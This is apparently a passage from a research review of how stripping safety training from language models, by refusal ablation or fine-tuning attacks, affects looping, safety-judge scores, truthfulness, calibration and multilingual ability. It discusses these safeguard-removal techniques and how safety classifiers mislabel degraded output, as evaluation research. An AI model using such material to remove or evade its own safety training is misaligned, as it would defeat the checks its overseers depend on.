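Temperature should be treated the same way. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable token. This makes runs repeatable but also makes the model more likely to get stuck repeating itself, and most developers of reasoning models advise against it. If Abliterlitics ran GSM8K at temperature zero, as it did its safety test, users with the recommended settings might see fewer unfinished answers than the table shows.

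Pipis and colleagues ran a more informative check on one small model that had learned from a larger one. They cut off its text just before it began to loop and had the larger model continue. The larger model did not get stuck and made good progress. An evaluator could likewise give a stripped model's unfinished reasoning to the original model. If the original completes it correctly, the text so far was sound and the stripped model failed at the next step. If the original also gets stuck, the trouble began earlier or the problem is hard for both models.

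All of these checks need the original model's failures as a baseline, because unaltered models loop too. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, found that unaltered Gemma 4 models repeated themselves up to 95% of the time on some prompts that called for long factual lists, such as every episode of a television series. According to an individual developer's model card, *gemma 4 12b it flint section*, the unaltered Gemma 4 12B looped on 6% of GSM8K problems but 28% of HumanEval programming problems at temperature zero, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The GSM8K figure is close to the 7.6% of unfinished responses that Abliterlitics recorded. Someone who tested only a stripped version on programming might therefore blame the stripping for all of its loops.

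### When a safety judge reads nonsense

Lost coherence can also distort the evidence on whether models stripped of safety training comply with harmful requests. Evaluators usually measure compliance with an automated judge, a model trained or instructed to label replies as safe or unsafe.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small chat models on harmless data, without trying to remove their safety training. Two of the five datasets called for very short answers: a single letter for ARC, the science test, and yes or no for BoolQ. The researchers then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the replies.

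| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy on the training task | Replies judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Before ARC training | 78.2% | 27.0% |
| After ARC training | 86.9% | 48.7% |
| Before BoolQ training | 87.2% | 27.0% |
| After BoolQ training | 90.1% | 5.2% |

The last column is misleading where it makes the model look dangerous after training on science questions and safe after training on reading comprehension. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the outputs and found that models trained on these two datasets had often carried the short answer format over to the safety questions. In one ARC-trained version, most replies were a single character, and Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe, although a reply such as "B" gives no harmful help. The researchers concluded that these labels reflected a lack of capability, not a lack of safety.

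The accuracy column matters just as much for claims that a model has kept its abilities. Arditi and colleagues used ARC as one of their tests for damage, but here the ARC score rose by almost nine points in a model that had largely stopped answering open questions in sentences. Training on ARC itself is an extreme case, and there is no sign that removing safety training by fine-tuning usually has a similar effect. Still, the result shows that fine-tuning can raise a multiple-choice score while ruining free-form replies.

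Studies of models whose safety training has been removed count broken output differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave unfinished reasoning a harm score of zero, to avoid exaggerating the effect of their intervention. With that intervention, gpt-oss-20b left 39.9% of its responses unfinished, so its average score could not exceed about 0.6 out of 1, however harmful the rest were. Abliterlitics instructed its judge to treat loops without real content as refusals. Young classified degenerate responses separately and did not count them as refusals. The same repeated text could therefore make a model look safer in one study than in another.

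Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that evaluators always use a separate small model to measure the perplexity of the replies themselves. High perplexity is a good sign of gibberish, but this measure would probably miss loops, because a sentence that has already appeared twenty times is easy to predict. Counting repeated passages, as Pipis and colleagues did, would catch those.

### Short replies rarely break down

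Young's results are the best evidence that refusal ablation usually leaves a model coherent. Every original and edited model answered 1,322 prompts, and a program flagged replies that were empty, repetitive or mostly unprintable characters. It flagged no more than 0.6% of the replies, about eight, from any of the 42 main edited models.

But Young switched reasoning off and stopped each reply at 512 tokens. Among the edited models' replies to harmful prompts, this limit cut off 65.8% of those the judge did not class as refusals. The program also couldn't flag fluent text that contradicts itself or goes off topic. Young's capability tests allowed somewhat longer replies, but never more than 2,048 tokens.

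A low rate of breakdown within 512 tokens doesn't guarantee a low rate in longer replies. If 0.6% of replies broke down within 512 tokens and the risk per token stayed the same, about 9% would break down within 8,192. The risk per token may well rise or fall, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that Young's figure and the much higher ones for Gemma 4 12B can both be right. When Abliterlitics gave that model 400 harmful prompts, with reasoning and a limit of 8,096 tokens, even the original gave no answer to 58 of them (14.5%), and Version B gave no answer to 126.

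### Long-form writing

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares a model's long-form writing before and after its safety training is removed, whether by refusal ablation or by fine-tuning. GSM8K and AIME check one final number, so they can't show whether characters stay consistent through a ten-page story or whether a long report contradicts itself. Claims that models keep their ability to write such texts are currently extrapolated from shorter work.

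Methods for measuring damage in long answers already exist. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, found that 58% of the lines in a typical output from another model, LongWriter-Zero-32B, were exact copies of earlier lines. The repetition grew with the length of the story, so a test with short stories would have missed much of it. *Antislop* (2025) uses a judge model to score creative writing from 0 to 20 on qualities including coherence, repetition, and consistency of tense and perspective.

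An evaluator could ask the original model and the stripped version for the same stories at 500, 2,000 and 8,000 words, count the repeated lines in each part, and have a judge compare the stories without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluator could also use the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues designed, which can be made any length and lets a program check every step. If the two models performed equally well at the shortest length and the gap between them grew with length, that would be much better evidence of accumulating errors than any of the results above, which mix the effect of length with differences in difficulty, settings and models.

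## Do stripped models become less truthful or less well calibrated?

Refusal ablation appears to make models less truthful. Their TruthfulQA scores fall fairly consistently, even when their other scores hold steady. There is far less evidence on whether stripped models become overconfident in their answers, and the most detailed comes from an experiment with share prices.

### The fall on TruthfulQA

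TruthfulQA has 817 questions. Studies of stripped models mostly use its multiple-choice form, which has two scores, MC1 and MC2. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), a paper on reducing false answers, defines both. The model doesn't write an answer for either score. Instead, the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option. For MC1, the model gets the mark if the one true option has the highest probability. MC2 questions can have several true options, and the score is their combined share of the probability. If that share drops from 0.60 to 0.52 on a question, the MC2 score for that question falls by eight points, even though the model may still rank a true answer first.

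Arditi and colleagues reported a consistent fall in TruthfulQA scores, averaging 3.2 points across their 13 models. Within each of the five model families, the larger models lost less. For example, the smallest Qwen model lost 4.6 points and the largest lost 1.4.

Two tests from June 2026 found bigger losses in two newer models, neither of which is small. One compared a widely downloaded stripped version of Qwen3.5-27B with its original. The other used Llama-3.3-70B and was part of *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models translate and summarise criminal rulings for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

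| Models after refusal ablation | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 13 chat models, 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | −5.9 to −1.0 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.75 (MC1), −6.87 (MC2) | −0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −7.1 | −0.7 |

The Llama model also lost 0.2 points on HellaSwag and gained 0.5 on IFEval, so a model card with only those two scores and MMLU would show no notable damage.

The drop in Qwen's MC1 score is too large to be chance. The score fell from 40.27% to 34.52%, or from 329 right answers out of 817 to 282. A net loss of 47 could plausibly be luck only if more than 570 answers had switched between right and wrong, and an edit that changed that many answers would not have left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

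### Fine-tuning did more damage, of several kinds

The results above all concern refusal ablation. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared it with fine-tuning as a way to remove safety training. He tested both methods on the same six models, three ordinary chat models and three reasoning models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. His TruthfulQA score is the average of MC1 and MC2.

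He also tested truthfulness with TofuEval, in which the model reads a transcript of a city council meeting and summarises what the speakers said on a given topic. A judge model then checks whether the summary agrees with the transcript. Because the facts are all in the transcript, a model can do well without remembering anything about the world. The table shows the average change in percentage points, with the range across the six models in brackets.

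| Measure | Refusal ablation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score | −3.6 (−6.2 to −0.9) | −8.9 (−13.2 to −6.3) |
| Summaries that contradict or go beyond the transcript | −1.7 (−11.4 to +4.0) | +41.2 (+28.0 to +66.0) |
| MMLU score | −1.7 (−4.4 to −0.1) | −7.6 (−10.8 to −4.6) |

The models reported the meetings about as accurately after refusal ablation as before, but much less accurately after fine-tuning. In one reasoning model, the share of faulty summaries rose from 25.3% to 91.3%.

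The fine-tuning column doesn't isolate a loss of truthfulness, because other scores fell too. MMLU fell in every fine-tuned model, and IFEval fell by at least 27 points in five of the six, so some of the faulty summaries may come from models that no longer followed the prompt. That can't explain all of them, since the sixth model's IFEval score stayed within a point of the original and its share of faulty summaries still rose from 38.7% to 69.3%.

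General damage doesn't seem to explain the TruthfulQA losses either, because they are almost unrelated to the MMLU losses across the six models. The model that lost the most on TruthfulQA (13.2 points) lost 4.8 points on MMLU, while the one that lost the least (6.3 points) lost 9.7. Six models are too few to settle this, and all six were fine-tuned with the same recipe. That recipe seems to have been damaging, since the Llama 2 models that Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned kept their MMLU scores.

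### Has the model forgotten, or does it answer differently?

Refusal ablation gives a cleaner case because it changes little else. The drop in TruthfulQA scores has three main possible explanations: the model has lost knowledge, it has become more willing to go along with popular beliefs, or the test's answer options make a harmless change look like a loss of truthfulness.

The MMLU scores make lost knowledge an unlikely explanation for the drop in TruthfulQA scores. An edit that erased facts at random should also erase facts about medicine and law, which MMLU tests, yet Llama-3.3-70B lost ten times as many points on TruthfulQA as on MMLU. This isn't conclusive, since MMLU doesn't cover popular misconceptions, and an edit could in principle erase only the facts that correct them.

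Some evidence suggests that the score can move this far without any change in general knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a paper about making models forget hazardous material, altered two models with 7 billion parameters by shifting their internal activity in a direction associated with true statements. Their multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores rose by 6.6 points on average, while their MMLU scores held steady. A shift in a random direction raised the TruthfulQA scores by only 0.1 and 0.4 points. The 6.6-point gain is about as large as the losses in Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the shift is unlikely to have taught the models new facts. However, the researchers found the "truth" direction using half of TruthfulQA's questions, so it may partly capture the style of the test's correct answers.

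Arditi and colleagues give an example that fits the second explanation. They asked the original and edited versions of Llama-3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model replied that the government does not lie about this and that there is no conclusive evidence for alien ships. The edited model also said there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why a government might hide the truth, such as national security and fear of panic. It still stated the relevant fact but no longer corrected the question's premise. TruthfulQA has categories on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies.

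Correcting a false premise is like refusing in that the model doesn't give users what they asked for, so an edit aimed at refusal could plausibly weaken both. Many of TruthfulQA's true answers are also denials or hedges, such as "No, goldfish can remember things for months" or "There is no evidence that it does." A model that became slightly less likely to say no would lose points on these questions regardless of what it knew.

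*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. It reports that information about refusal and about hallucination partly overlaps in the same attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. This evidence comes from work on the reverse effect, which found that making models hallucinate less can weaken their refusals.

The overlap may vary between families. In Llama 3.2 3B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found separate signals for whether an attempted answer was wrong and for declining to answer. It concluded that a single signal for both fits Qwen3 better than Llama, though the Qwen3 evidence was weak because the model rarely refused. If a single signal does fit Qwen3 better, refusal ablation should hurt Qwen3 more than Llama. But in Halloran's tests, ablation lowered TruthfulQA scores by 0.9 points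 for the Qwen3-4B chat model and 2.8 for the Llama-3.1-8B chat model. So the overlap doesn't yet predict which models will lose most.

The third explanation concerns some questions whose false options largely repeat one another. An invented example would be "They forget everything", "They remember for three seconds", "They can't form memories" and "They remember for months". Anyone can pick the last option as the odd one out without knowing the question. TruthfulQA now has a later official version with only two options per question, one true and one false, which removes that clue.

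This flaw matters less in the usual set-up, because the model never sees the list of options. The evaluator gives it only the question and measures the probability of each option separately, so the model can't spot the odd one out. But this kind of scoring also rewards familiar wording. Popular false beliefs tend to come in stock phrases, which are easy to predict, while the true answers are often longer and more qualified. If refusal ablation made a model assign slightly more probability to stock phrases, its score would fall even if it became no less truthful in conversation.

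Free writing would be a better test, but the evidence from it is sparse and mixed. A forum post from July 2026, which the site's automated filter against AI-written work rejected, reports that one model answered 30.6% of TruthfulQA questions with a false statement after refusal ablation, up from 18.6%, while another model's rate stayed about the same. Halloran's council summaries show no general rise in false statements. In the study by Wuhrmann and colleagues, the stripped model was if anything more faithful to its source. It left out or softened explicit details in 3.7% of its summaries of criminal rulings, compared with 12.3% for the original model. They are cautious about this result because the judge models agreed only moderately on what counted as softening and the two models' summaries differed in length.

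These results are consistent if refusal ablation mainly changes how a model responds to a false belief and has little effect on how accurately it reports a text it has just read. A change in disposition therefore most likely explains most of the drop, though the multiple-choice scores can't distinguish a tendency to agree with the user from a tendency to choose familiar phrases. First-token KL divergence probably wouldn't reveal either tendency, since evaluators usually measure it on ordinary requests that contain no misconception.

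To test whether a stripped model has lost facts or has only stopped correcting false beliefs, an evaluator could write two versions of each question, one that assumes the false belief and one that asks neutrally, and have the original and stripped models answer both in free text. If the stripped model did worse only when the question assumed the false belief, it would still be able to give the facts but would have stopped using them to correct the question.

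### What calibration measures

A less truthful model does less harm if it signals when its answers are uncertain. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about nine times in ten when it is 90% confident. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100, or infer it from the probability the model assigns to its answer.

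The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. With $N$ answers in total, and $n_b$ answers in group $b$ with average confidence $c_b$ and a share $a_b$ right,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b\rvert.$$

Suppose a model and its stripped version answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right, but state different levels of confidence.

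| Model | Answers | Confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, surer answers | 5 | 90% | 4 (80%) |
| Original, less sure answers | 5 | 60% | 3 (60%) |
| Stripped version | 10 | 95% | 7 (70%) |

For the original,

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\lvert 0.80 - 0.90\rvert + \tfrac{5}{10}\lvert 0.60 - 0.60\rvert = 0.05.$$

The stripped version's ten answers all fall in one group, so its ECE is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. Both models give the same ten answers, seven of them right. But anyone who relied on the stripped version's confidence would act on its three wrong answers as readily as on the seven right ones.

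MMLU accuracy can't show a difference in calibration, because it measures only whether the chosen option was right. Letter-probability scoring also gives an implied confidence for each answer, so anyone who saved the probabilities for a stripped model and its original could calculate both models' expected calibration error (ECE) without rerunning them.

A model that said 70% for all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises this as well as poor calibration. Lower is better. In the example, the original model scores 0.205, a model that always says 70% scores 0.210, and the stripped version scores 0.273.

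The Brier scores of real models with nearly equal accuracy can differ by about as much as those of this invented pair. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 unaltered commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 69.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.4%, but their ECEs were 0.096 and 0.198. Gemini's Brier score was 0.213, which is worse than the 0.1875 it would have got by guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time.

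The losses on TruthfulQA would also worsen calibration unless the stripped models' confidence fell too. If the stripped Qwen3.5-27B were as confident as the original model on the MC1 questions, its 5.75-point fall in accuracy would widen the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy by the same amount.

### Twenty-one thousand decisions about shares

The most detailed evidence on a stripped model's confidence comes from *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026). Fafuła asked models to predict whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the following week. He chose this task because it has nothing to do with refusal and is so close to a coin flip that no model could do it well. Any steady difference between a stripped model and its original would therefore reflect inclination rather than skill.

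The experiment compared the original and refusal-ablated versions of two models, Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (30 billion). Each version played the research director of a fund. It read a fixed bundle of analysts' briefs and a transcript of a debate about a share, then predicted whether the share would go up or down, gave its reasons, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and wrote one sentence admitting a weakness in its decision. Each version did this five times for each of 60 shares in each of 18 weeks, making 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in all. Both versions of each model read identical text, after Fafuła discarded and repeated one set of runs because of a fault in the chat template.

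The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove in this task. Their stripped versions still behaved differently.

| Change after refusal ablation | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of the admission | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

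The extra optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła registered the prediction in advance, and the 95% intervals, 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen, are well above zero. The gap appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family. The mostly rising market can't explain it, because the stripped and original models read the same briefs and the gap was also there in the weeks when share prices fell.

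Confidence rose substantially in the stripped Qwen models and fell slightly in the Gemma ones. Gemma's average hardly moved, but the share of decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. He had registered a prediction that stripped models would give fewer answers at 0.45 or below, but it failed because hardly any model ever went that low.

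Both stripped models used fewer words of doubt, even though Gemma's stated confidence had gone down. Fafuła settled on his list of words only after the runs, so this result is exploratory. These changes did not make the models less decisive. When asked the same question five times, all four models gave the same call 91% to 95% of the time.

Fafuła argues that these changes are shifts in disposition rather than signs of damage, because damage should produce noise and failures to follow instructions, and the models still produced valid output. This is convincing for Qwen, whose stripped version did as well as the original on every check of instruction following. It is a little less convincing for Gemma, whose stripped version named a concrete price or level that would change its decision in 85% of cases, down from 95% for the original. The experiment also covers only one task, in Polish, with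 one assigned role, and a single publisher made both stripped models. Fafuła notes that the optimism may be part of a general positivity that isn't specific to finance. That would also fit the TruthfulQA results, because the false answer there is often the agreeable one.

Fafuła doesn't report how often the calls were right at each level of confidence, so the experiment doesn't measure calibration, but it does allow a rough inference about Qwen. By his account, every model's calls were about as accurate as a coin flip, so a calibrated model would have stated a confidence of about 0.5. The original Qwen almost never stated a confidence as low as 0.60, and the stripped version's was 0.109 higher on average. Unless its accuracy rose by a similar amount, it became more overconfident. Fafuła has published all 21,600 decisions, so anyone with the share prices could compare each stated confidence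 with the outcome and calculate the ECE.

### The missing measurement

There appears to be no published expected calibration error (ECE) for a stripped model, whether its refusals were removed by ablation or by fine-tuning. The closest result is in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), where removing the refusal signal left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. There is no similar result for fine-tuned models, although there is more reason to check their calibration because they lose more accuracy.

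A stripped model's calibration would have to be compared with that of its own original, because unaltered models are often badly calibrated. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), three unaltered models had a median stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.95 on TruthfulQA, but their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. Their stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 54% to 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Someone who tested only the stripped version of such a model might blame the stripping for overconfidence that the original already had.

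Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's stated confidence. In the same study, a single correction for all models and tasks left an average ECE of 0.157, and fitting one to each task left 0.155, but fitting one to each combination of model and task lowered it to 0.072. A correction tuned on the original model may therefore not suit a stripped version swapped into the same system, even if the two are equally accurate.

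Refusals also complicate the comparison. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is well calibrated by construction. Suppose the original model refuses 20 of 200 questions, and the stripped version answers those 20 with 90% confidence and gets half of them right. The stripped version's ECE could then be up to 0.04 higher, even if its other 180 answers and their confidence were unchanged. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating ECE only on questions both models answered and reporting the stripped version's accuracy and confidence on the rest separately.

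## Are losses larger in languages other than English?

Nearly all the tests described so far used English questions. The few results from other languages suggest that refusal ablation does little harm to multiple-choice scores in any of them. One small model wrote noticeably worse in languages such as Polish and Slovak after ablation, but flaws in the data make the size of that loss uncertain, and a larger model didn't show it. The main published figures for removing safety training by fine-tuning include a large loss in Bengali that may not be real.

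### Why an English test can miss damage

A model's abilities in different languages rely partly on the same components. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) identified the attention heads that matter most for translation in two models and switched them off. Translation into all eight target languages got worse, by about twice as much as when the researchers switched off random heads. Switching off the translation heads also affected performance on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU that doesn't require the model to translate. Damage to shared components like these should affect performance in English too.

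Other parts of a model mostly serve one language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) disturbed neurons in two small Llama models. Disturbing the neurons that Hindi and English share had mild effects. Disturbing the language-specific ones made one model switch from Hindi to fluent English in many of its texts. This improved (lowered) its perplexity, because English is easier for it to predict. Neither study removed safety training, but an edit that mainly affected language-specific parts could leave English scores almost unchanged.

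Models also give the right word a smaller lead over wrong ones in languages with little training data. A small shift in probability can change a close choice between two words, just as it can between two multiple-choice options. The correct noun ending in Latvian may be only slightly more probable than a wrong one, whereas the right word in English usually has a wide lead. An edit of the same size could therefore cause more mistakes in Latvian.

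### Choosing an answer and writing one

Suppose an evaluator translates the insulin question from the first section into Slovak. A model that understands the question can pick B without writing any Slovak. Suppose a nurse then asks it for a short explanation of insulin for a Slovak patient. That takes about forty words, most of them with grammatical endings that have to agree. With its safety training removed, the model might still pick B but get many of the endings wrong and finish the explanation in English. Its score on a translated MMLU would match the original model's even though the nurse would have to rewrite the explanation.

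A model's reasoning and its ability to answer in the right language can move in opposite directions. *When Less Language is More* (2025) suppressed language-specific components in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. In Thai, its reasoning scores rose by more than ten points, while a measure of whether it answered in the right language fell from 0.9 to below 0.4. This shows that a score for final answers can be misleading about a model's writing, although the experiment did not involve refusal ablation.

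### Fourteen languages and three English tests

Wang and colleagues studied refusal in 14 languages, including Arabic and Yoruba, and in several families of models. They conclude that refusal depends on much the same internal signal in every language where safety training has taken effect. But their evidence that a model stays capable when this signal is removed comes from only three tests of one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

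| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | ARC | Perplexity on Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 52.4 | 8.65 |
| After refusal ablation | 68.0 | 52.5 | 8.71 |
| After a comparison edit | 66.0 | 32.8 | 9.21 |

All three tests are in English (Wikitext is a collection of English Wikipedia articles), so the results cover only one of the 14 languages. The paper did test refusal, the subject of its main claim, in all 14. But its statement that the model keeps its capacity doesn't specify a language, and a reader could easily assume it applies to Thai or Korean too.

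Even in English, a loss that is clear on one benchmark may barely show on another, as in the last row of the table. The researchers tried other edits of the same kind for comparison, and one of them cut the ARC score to 32.8, not far above the 25 expected from guessing, but lowered MMLU by only 2.5 points.

The compliance rates in the other 13 languages can't show how well the replies were written, because Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English before a classifier judged them. A translation program can turn clumsy Korean, or text in the wrong language, into acceptable English.

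### Two Llama models before and after

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, a study of how safety training carries over from one language to another. They gave new safety training to versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that other people had stripped by refusal ablation. They tested the models at each stage, so the effect of the ablation can be separated from that of the later training.

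On Global-MMLU, ablation lowered the average over 11 languages from 53.5% to 52.4% for the 8B model and from 73.4% to 73.0% for the 70B model. The 8B model lost most in Korean (2.2 points) and Chinese (2.1), compared with 1.5 in English and 0.1 in Portuguese. Its Korean score was lower than its English score to begin with, at 48.2%, so the Korean loss was about 9% of the model's lead over random guessing, compared with 4% in English. The 70B model lost no more than 0.7 points in any language. The later safety training lowered scores by at most 0.74 points in any language.

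To test the models' writing, Krasnodębska and colleagues wrote 50 harmless prompts per language, asking for things like a rephrased sentence, an opinion or a polite request. A judge model graded each reply from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning whether it did what the prompt asked. They also used 1,400 harmful prompts per language to check how often the models replied in the language of the prompt. The table shows the 8B model's results before and after refusal ablation.

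| Language | Global-MMLU | Replies in the right language | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.9% → 64.5% | 100.0% → 99.8% | 4.48 → 4.67 |
| German | 54.1% → 53.4% | 100.0% → 88.1% | 3.58 → 3.17 |
| Polish | 50.2% → 48.7% | 100.0% → 91.1% | 3.56 → 2.50 |
| Czech | 50.9% → 49.9% | 99.9% → 82.1% | 3.24 → 2.67 |
| Lithuanian | 42.1% → 40.9% | 99.8% → 90.0% | 1.82 → 1.53 |

Removing safety training lowered Global-MMLU scores by 1.5 points in both Polish and English, but correctness fell by more than a point in Polish and rose slightly in English. In Czech, nearly a fifth of the stripped model's replies were no longer in Czech.

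The next table adds the later safety training, which used examples in either all 12 of the study's languages or English alone. It shows average correctness for six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six that the researchers class as low-resource, meaning models have had less text to learn them from (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

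| Model and languages | Original | After ablation | Then safety training, 12 languages | Then safety training, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, high-resource | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| 8B, low-resource | 2.67 | 2.05 | 1.71 | 1.14 |
| 70B, high-resource | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.32 | 4.72 |
| 70B, low-resource | 4.01 | 4.15 | 3.31 | 3.48 |

In the 8B model, ablation lowered correctness by 0.62 in the low-resource languages and 0.17 in the others. Safety training in English then lowered it by another 0.91 in the low-resource languages. In the 70B model, the low-resource score rose slightly after ablation and fell only after the safety training. Comparing only the original and final scores would therefore wrongly attribute to ablation a loss that came mostly from restoring the safety training.

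In the 8B model, ablation lowered fluency from 2.50 to 2.05 in the low-resource languages, and safety training in all 12 languages brought it back to 2.46. In the high-resource languages, fluency rose from 3.51 to 4.31 after ablation and stayed there.

There are two reasons to doubt the 8B figures. In each of the six low-resource languages, the stripped model's fluency score is identical to its correctness score, so somebody probably copied one set into the wrong table. The scores show a fall whichever measure they belong to, but they can't establish that both measures fell. The original and stripped models also seem to have answered different numbers of prompts. An average of 50 whole-number grades always has an even second decimal digit, as the original's correctness scores do. The stripped model has scores such as 4.67 and 3.17, which are impossible with 50 prompts but fit 30.

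The stripped 8B model's fluency rose from 4.23 to 5.00 in English and from 3.33 to 4.57 in French, on prompts that nobody would expect a model to refuse. This is a bigger worry, because removing refusals shouldn't improve fluency on such prompts. The publisher probably changed the model in other ways too, and those changes could equally have caused the losses in Polish and Slovak. The 70B comparison has none of these oddities, and there ablation did no more harm in the low-resource languages than in the others.

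The check on reply language has a different weakness, because it uses harmful prompts. The original model usually refuses these briefly, while the stripped model writes a longer reply that has more chances to drift into English. Some models also refuse in English whatever the prompt's language. OpenAI's unaltered gpt-oss-20b replied in German to only about 1% of the German prompts, so a stripped version that answered them in German would seem to have become much better at German. Harmless prompts would avoid both problems. The stripped 70B model still replied in the right language at least 99.8% of the time, so long replies alone don't cause drift in a model that knows the language well.

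Krasnodębska and colleagues also tried translating each prompt into English, letting the model answer in English, and translating the reply back. For low-resource languages, this gave the 8B models, including the unaltered original, better scores than answering directly. The original could evidently do more of the tasks than its direct answers in Latvian or Slovak suggested. An evaluator could use the same method to find out what a model has lost after its safety training is removed. If its scores recover when it works in English, it still has the skill and has become worse at reading or writing the other language.

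### Translating criminal rulings

The study for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court used tasks closer to real work. Wuhrmann and colleagues took 100 passages from public criminal rulings, 71 in German and 29 in French, and had a model translate them so that each existed in German, French, Italian and English. They made 5,200 prompts from these passages, each asking for a translation or a summary. They compared Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the large TruthfulQA loss, before and after refusal ablation.

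Three judge models graded translations on accuracy and tone, and summaries on content and structure, from 1 to 5. The judges were told to ignore any warnings the model added and to mark down softened or missing details. Average translation grades fell slightly with every judge.

| Judge | Original | After refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo | 4.62 | 4.55 |
| Mistral | 4.14 | 4.13 |
| DeepSeek | 4.47 | 4.38 |

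These losses are small, and grades on a demanding task like this one are better evidence of usefulness than a multiple-choice score. But the researchers did not compare the judges' grades with those of human experts, and the judges disagreed about which output language was worst. The study does not report the stripped model's grades separately for each language, so the average could hide a larger loss in Italian, for example.

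It also doesn't report whether the stripped model always answered in the requested language. Frequent lapses would probably have lowered the translation grades by more than 0.09, since a translation into the wrong language fails the task, but the judges' instructions don't mention such lapses. All four languages are high-resource, so the results don't cover low-resource languages, where damage is most likely.

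Stripping may have improved the summaries. The drop in the share with softened or omitted details, mentioned in the previous section, comes from a single judge. But when the researchers read some of the summaries, they found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the stripped model kept. A member of the court's IT staff who tried the stripped model informally found it wordier, which may be part of the reason it left out less. In translations, the rate of softened or omitted details was near zero for both models.

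### Fine-tuning in one language, testing in another

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence on removal by fine-tuning, in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*. They removed the safety training from Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning them on harmful examples in a single language, then tested the models on a translated version of MMLU. The table gives the scores for Qwen2-7B, in percent.

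| Language of the fine-tuning data | English | Chinese | Italian | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 67.3 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 50.5 |
| English | 69.5 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 51.1 | 42.0 |
| Italian | 69.4 | 63.2 | 60.6 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| Chinese | 69.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 51.3 | 42.4 |

In Poppi and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on English data raised one model's English score by 2.2 points but lowered its Bengali score by 8.5, a third of its margin over random guessing. Taken at face value, these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the models kept their multilingual abilities. Under a rule like TamperBench's, which allows a fall of a tenth, the model would fail in Bengali despite passing in English.

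The loss may not be real, though. If fine-tuning had damaged the model's Bengali, the damage should depend at least a little on the training language, but the three stripped versions score almost the same in every column. Other versions that kept only some of the fine-tuning changes scored 42.0% to 42.1% in Bengali. It is also odd that training on harmful requests should raise the score on an English knowledge test. A simpler explanation is that the researchers tested the original model under different conditions, for example with another prompt format. Rerunning the original with the same set-up would show whether the loss is real.

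The Llama model's results look more ordinary. Removing its safety training with English data lowered its scores by 0.6 points in English, 1.2 in French and 1.1 in Hindi, and raised its Tagalog score by 0.7. But the original model scored only 31.9% in Tagalog, so that score had little room to fall.

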